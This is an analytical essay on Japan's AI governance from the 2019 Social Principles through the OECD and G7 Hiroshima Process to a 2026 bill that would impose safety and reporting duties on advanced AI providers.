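The OECD's expert group on AI began meeting in September 2018 to prepare a recommendation to governments. Sudoh and Hirano represented Japan in the group while also serving on the drafting council. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Sudoh told the council in December that the group had spent eight or nine hours in Paris on its draft, defining terms such as well-being, transparency and accountability. A member from MIT had called Japan's work "excellent" after Sudoh described it there. The United States had shown little enthusiasm at the first meeting but was cooperating by the second.

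Sudoh also brought ideas back from the OECD. He thought that Japan's text needed more on governance and more encouragement for industry, and noted that the OECD was covering both. When the newspaper Nikkei reported that the council wanted to hold companies accountable and to see new legislation, he told the members that the council had no such plan and, like the OECD, was collecting best practice without binding anyone. The minutes show the two drafts developing at the same time, with the same two men carrying ideas between them, but do not identify a sentence that went from Japan's text into the OECD's.

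The OECD adopted its AI recommendation in May 2019, two months after Japan adopted its principles. The recommendation covers inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Most of this overlaps with Japan's text, but also with what European experts were writing at the time. Fair competition, the idea supposedly original to Japan, is not among the OECD's main headings.

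Japan had planned to present its principles at the G20, which it chaired in 2019. The G20's digital ministers met in Tsukuba that June and endorsed non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's recommendation, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019) reports. As host, Japan could put AI on the agenda, and the G20 text uses the phrase "human-centred approach", but any influence from the Social Principles came through the OECD at best.

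The AI Guidelines for Business date Japan's international leadership on AI from a proposal it made to G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016. That may well be fair. The proposal came almost three years before the Social Principles, so they can't have been the start of that leadership.

### The Hiroshima Process

The Hiroshima Process began after the May 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima, when Japan held the presidency and governments were worried about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On 30 October the G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems and a voluntary code of conduct that explains how to follow them. In December the digital ministers extended the principles to everyone who develops, supplies or uses these systems and added a twelfth, on responsible use. They combined the principles and code with an OECD report on generative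 AI and a set of joint projects, as *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* sets out.

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the voluntary code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* (2024). The resulting reporting scheme opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions about the code's eleven actions, such as how they test a model before release or report incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

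The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025, nine of them Japanese, and 35 from January to November 2026, eight of them Japanese. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, NEC, Fujitsu, NTT and a preparatory school in Korea reported in both years. No Chinese organisation is on the list. The OECD does not check the reports before publishing them, so they contain organisations' unverified claims about what they do.

A simpler version of the scheme followed on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to report under it. By the end of November, fewer than half of the organisations named in the announcement had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among those missing, although organisations can report at any time and some may be late.

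The code has little in common with the Social Principles. Under the code, developers should have people attack a model to find its weaknesses, watch for misuse after release, publish what the model can and can't do, and guard against insider threats. They should also label AI-generated content where feasible and protect intellectual property. The 2019 text hardly covers these subjects, partly because it was written for the state and partly because few people then expected such systems to be available to anyone with a browser four years later. The two documents overlap mostly on privacy, education, and the use of AI against problems such as climate change.

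In the AI Guidelines for Business, the ministries labelled each of the twelve Hiroshima principles with the common principles it relates to. Five have the label for accountability, while transparency, security and innovation have four each. None has the label for the human-centric principle or for fair competition. The missing human-centric label does not necessarily mean that the idea is absent, because the ministries regard human-centricity as the basis of everything else. Still, someone who read only the Hiroshima texts would have trouble guessing that Japan had started from a vision of a human-centred society.

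The Hiroshima Process guiding principles name the OECD's AI principles as their basis, so the documented link to the Social Principles is again indirect. The Hiroshima Process's influence on Japanese policy is much easier to document, because the ministries copied its twelve principles into their guidelines. Version 1.2 of the guidelines asks companies that work with advanced AI to act in line with those principles, whereas the previous version told companies to comply.

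Perhaps by accident, the code fits the layer of developers' principles that the drafting council left empty in the 2019 scheme, although governments rather than developers wrote it.

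## Is it a weakness that the principles bind no one?

On 27 November 2018, Nikkei reported on its front page that Japan would make companies responsible for explaining the decisions of the AI they use, for example on loans or hiring. The seven principles would also serve as a basis for legislation. One aim was to spare foreign firms in Japan the turmoil of following their own rules or those of their home country, according to ST Office Tokyo's English version of the story, *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*.

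Worried enquiries followed, and Sudoh opened the drafting council's meeting on 13 December with the denial described above. He preferred the Mainichi newspaper's headline, which put using AI ahead of regulating it, and called it a realistic account of the council's position.

Later in the meeting, Hatori asked that the document state whether it was comparable to a constitution, a law or a mere guideline, and whether anyone could punish violators. Sudoh answered that it was a set of ideals, and in that sense might be compared to a constitution, but that it had no binding force. He hoped that others would write guidelines to reflect it. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the official in charge agreed.

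The adopted text has no plain statement of the kind Hatori wanted. The Cabinet Office version uses the phrase "non-regulatory, non-binding framework" only in the passage on the principles that developers should write for themselves. The council wrote that governance should use the law as well as industry's own initiative, so it did not rule out legislation. But it told the government to reform any existing regulation that holds AI back.

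### The case for soft law

The economy ministry defended this approach in its 2021 report *AI Governance in Japan*, which concluded that binding rules for AI systems in general were unnecessary for the time being. The ministry was concerned that detailed rules would fall behind the technology and hold back innovation.

The EU's AI law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, while California and some other American states set the line at 10²⁶. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a member of a Japanese government working group pointed out in October 2026 that the amount of computation will fall, so the law would also need a way to measure what models can do. This is a good reason to keep numbers out of a statute, but a law can impose a duty and leave the numbers to later rules.

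Soft law's speed also has a drawback, because it comes partly from giving fewer people a chance to contest the rules. In June 2026 the government gave the public less than a week to comment on a draft of its AI policy plan. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that this was far too short and asked for about a month, as the drafting council had allowed in 2019. It had made the same complaint about the government's guideline under the AI law. The panel now revising the list of risks in the AI Guidelines for Business has not published its secretariat's papers from any of its first three meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

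A better argument is that existing laws still apply. A bank that misuses personal data breaks the law whether or not it used AI. In February 2025 two government advisory bodies, AI戦略会議 and AI制度研究会, recommended using existing laws for each industry to deal with particular harms, and guidelines in line with the OECD and the Hiroshima Process to cover what AI systems have in common. They had held seven meetings and hearings with 15 researchers, companies and others.

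The weakness is that those laws mostly govern the use of AI and leave the development and testing of models unregulated, as a member of the 2026 working group observed. For example, a financial regulator can question a bank about its lending model, but nobody has the same authority over the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

Defenders of soft law also argued that countries agree more easily on non-binding texts. That was plausible in 2018, when the United States was lukewarm even about a non-binding OECD recommendation. But *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024), a draft by four lawyers and a professor for the ruling party's AI project team, described Europe, the United States and China as heading towards legal regulation of the most advanced models. Once the EU and California have binding rules, a country that wants to match its partners has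 a reason to legislate too.

Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party settled on a compromise in April 2024. Its white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), based policy on voluntary action and added only the minimum necessary hard law. In the subtitle, the party promised to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

### The case against it

The obvious objection is that a company can ignore a voluntary principle without legal penalty. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They note that voluntary guidance can explain good practice in more detail than a law but creates no penalty for those who ignore it. They assess written policies, not compliance, so their work does not show that Japanese companies behave worse without penalties. Some firms may follow guidance to protect their reputation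 or satisfy customers.

Soft law also offers no remedy. If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant nothing about the model that assessed her, she can't sue under the Social Principles. She needs another law that covers her case, and the defenders reply that there often is one.

The lack of monitoring seems more serious to me than either of these, if only because it weakens the evidence that soft law works. The drafting council gave nobody the job of checking whether anyone follows the principles. If a government hears of few violations, companies may be behaving well, or nobody may have checked.

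Eleven of the 25 drafters held company posts, and the council softened its clauses on privacy and explanation, which also raises the suspicion that companies wrote the rules to suit themselves. But lawyers and academics made several of the arguments for softening those clauses, and people who build AI systems know what is feasible.

The 2026 working group proposed penalties even though its seven members included the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and Miho Naganuma of Keidanren, who had sat on the drafting council as an employee of NEC. I don't think this is strong evidence that companies will accept rules that bind them, because the penalties would fall on a handful of developers of very powerful models, most of them probably foreign, while the clauses that the council softened in 2018 would have affected nearly every company represented on it.

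Companies disagree about how much to leave to voluntary action. The working group heard from six of them on 11 November 2026, and a later report by 日本時事新聞 summarises the papers of three. Google advised against a "rigid" approach and against any duties before a product's release. It wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to protect trade secrets and to treat foreign and domestic services the same. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and supported government oversight of the most advanced models, with reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked that every country accept the same evaluation and the same report, which would save global companies from repeating work.

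### What the AI law of 2025 lets the state do

Japan's parliament passed the AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says Japan needed the law because it was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the risks. The law set up an AI strategy headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every minister joins, and required the government to write an AI Basic Plan.

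Article 16 contains the state's main powers. The government collects information about AI development and use, and analyses cases where improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights. It can then offer companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are asked to cooperate with public policy, but neither article carries a penalty.

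Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that harms several people. Officials could ask the company what happened, study its answer, and advise it to add safeguards. If the company did not reply or did not follow the advice, the AI law would give them no way to compel it. Prabhakar and colleagues add public disclosure to the list of tools, which might well matter to a company that depends on public trust.

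The working group discussed these limits at its first meeting, on 28 October 2026. The minutes don't name the speakers. One member said that collecting information voluntarily worked in some areas and failed in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another noted that Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is doubtful whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely.

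On 18 November the group disclosed that some companies had refused to cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. This is the most direct evidence against the voluntary approach, since the companies declined even a state request backed by statute. 日本時事新聞 points out that the group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so no one can judge whether the companies withheld something important or were just slow with paperwork.

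### From the AI Basic Plan to a bill with penalties

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline of the plan aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government began revising the plan only about six months later. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the June 2026 draft stressed the growing danger of cyberattacks that exploit AI, and officials had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

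Prime Minister Takaichi's AI headquarters settled the draft of the second plan on 10 July. In remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office, she promised to review the AI law and related systems so that the government could evaluate advanced AI, and to thoroughly overhaul regulations to treat AI as a given.

The government was still using persuasion. In August it issued guiding principles that urge AI companies to disclose the data their systems learn from. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reports that the principles also cover foreign companies that offer AI in Japan. That same summer, the government was preparing to require disclosure of another kind of information.

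Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the working group that took up the review. On 11 November its secretariat presented a two-by-two grid that separated AI above a certain level of performance from all other AI, and certain specific risks from all other risks. The secretariat saw a strong need for new law in only one case, specific risks from high-performance AI. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with the other three.

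A week later the group defined the specific risks as misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption to society. Companies that provide sufficiently capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand information, recommend measures and issue orders. The group also wanted a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that evaluates models.

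The group called its penalties "indirect". If criminals used a company's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the company would have to report this, and officials could ask what safeguards it had and order it to strengthen them. It would face punishment for withholding the report or defying an order, but not for having had poor safeguards. At the October meeting, members had also raised the possibility of direct punishment and emergency orders where public safety is at stake.

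The duties would cover foreign services that enough people in Japan use. Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably be exempt. The group left open how capable a model must be before the duties apply, and how Japan would enforce an order against a company with no staff there. Enforcement would be even harder for models with freely downloadable weights, because their developers may be unknown.

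On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. It described the state's current authority as "said to be weak". A Kyodo report, relayed by the Chinese site IT Home in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), focuses more on AI that escapes control and mentions a duty to report serious accidents.

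The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. If that is right, the fines are small by European standards. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. A large developer could easily afford the Japanese fine, so the threat of prison or bad publicity might matter more.

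This was still an outline in early December 2026. The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament, and it had earlier planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year, according to IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), which cites Kyodo.

### What the change of course shows

The working group wrote that regulating the development and use of AI as such was "not appropriate" and that Japan had no need to change its policy of promoting both, so the bill is not an admission that the Social Principles have failed. The bill's reported duties overlap mainly with the security principle. They do not help the rejected loan applicant, and they leave education, privacy and fair competition unchanged.

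This gives some support to the case for soft law. Japan waited until a particular danger was clear, then used the review clause in its AI law to propose a narrow rule about 18 months after the law passed. A broad statute written in 2019, before generative AI spread, would probably have focused on the wrong systems.

The refusals under Article 16 are a reason to see the principles' lack of binding force as a weakness. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive, and Japan had chosen a system that let companies withhold it.

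Whether it matters that a principle binds no one therefore depends a lot on the principle. It is hard to imagine a court deciding whether society has become "overly dependent" on AI, so little is lost by leaving that as an ideal. A duty to report serious accidents, however, is specific enough for officials to check whether a company has met it. As early as December 2018, Koichi Hori told the drafting council that, in a recent discussion of AI with an adviser to Canada's innovation minister, he had suggested countries might begin by sharing best practice and information about problems when they occur. Japan is only now proposing to make companies report such problems.

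Meanwhile, deregulation continues on a much larger scale. 日本時事新聞 reported that a new government council under the Chief Cabinet Secretary invited companies in October to list the regulations that hinder them, and that its five topics include the review of the AI law, the tasks reserved for licensed professions and the status of contracts made by AI agents. The government now plans to examine more than 16,000 laws, regulations and rules to allow wider use of AI, according to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026). The drafting council asked for this kind of reform under its innovation principle, which may change more Japanese law than the other six principles combined.
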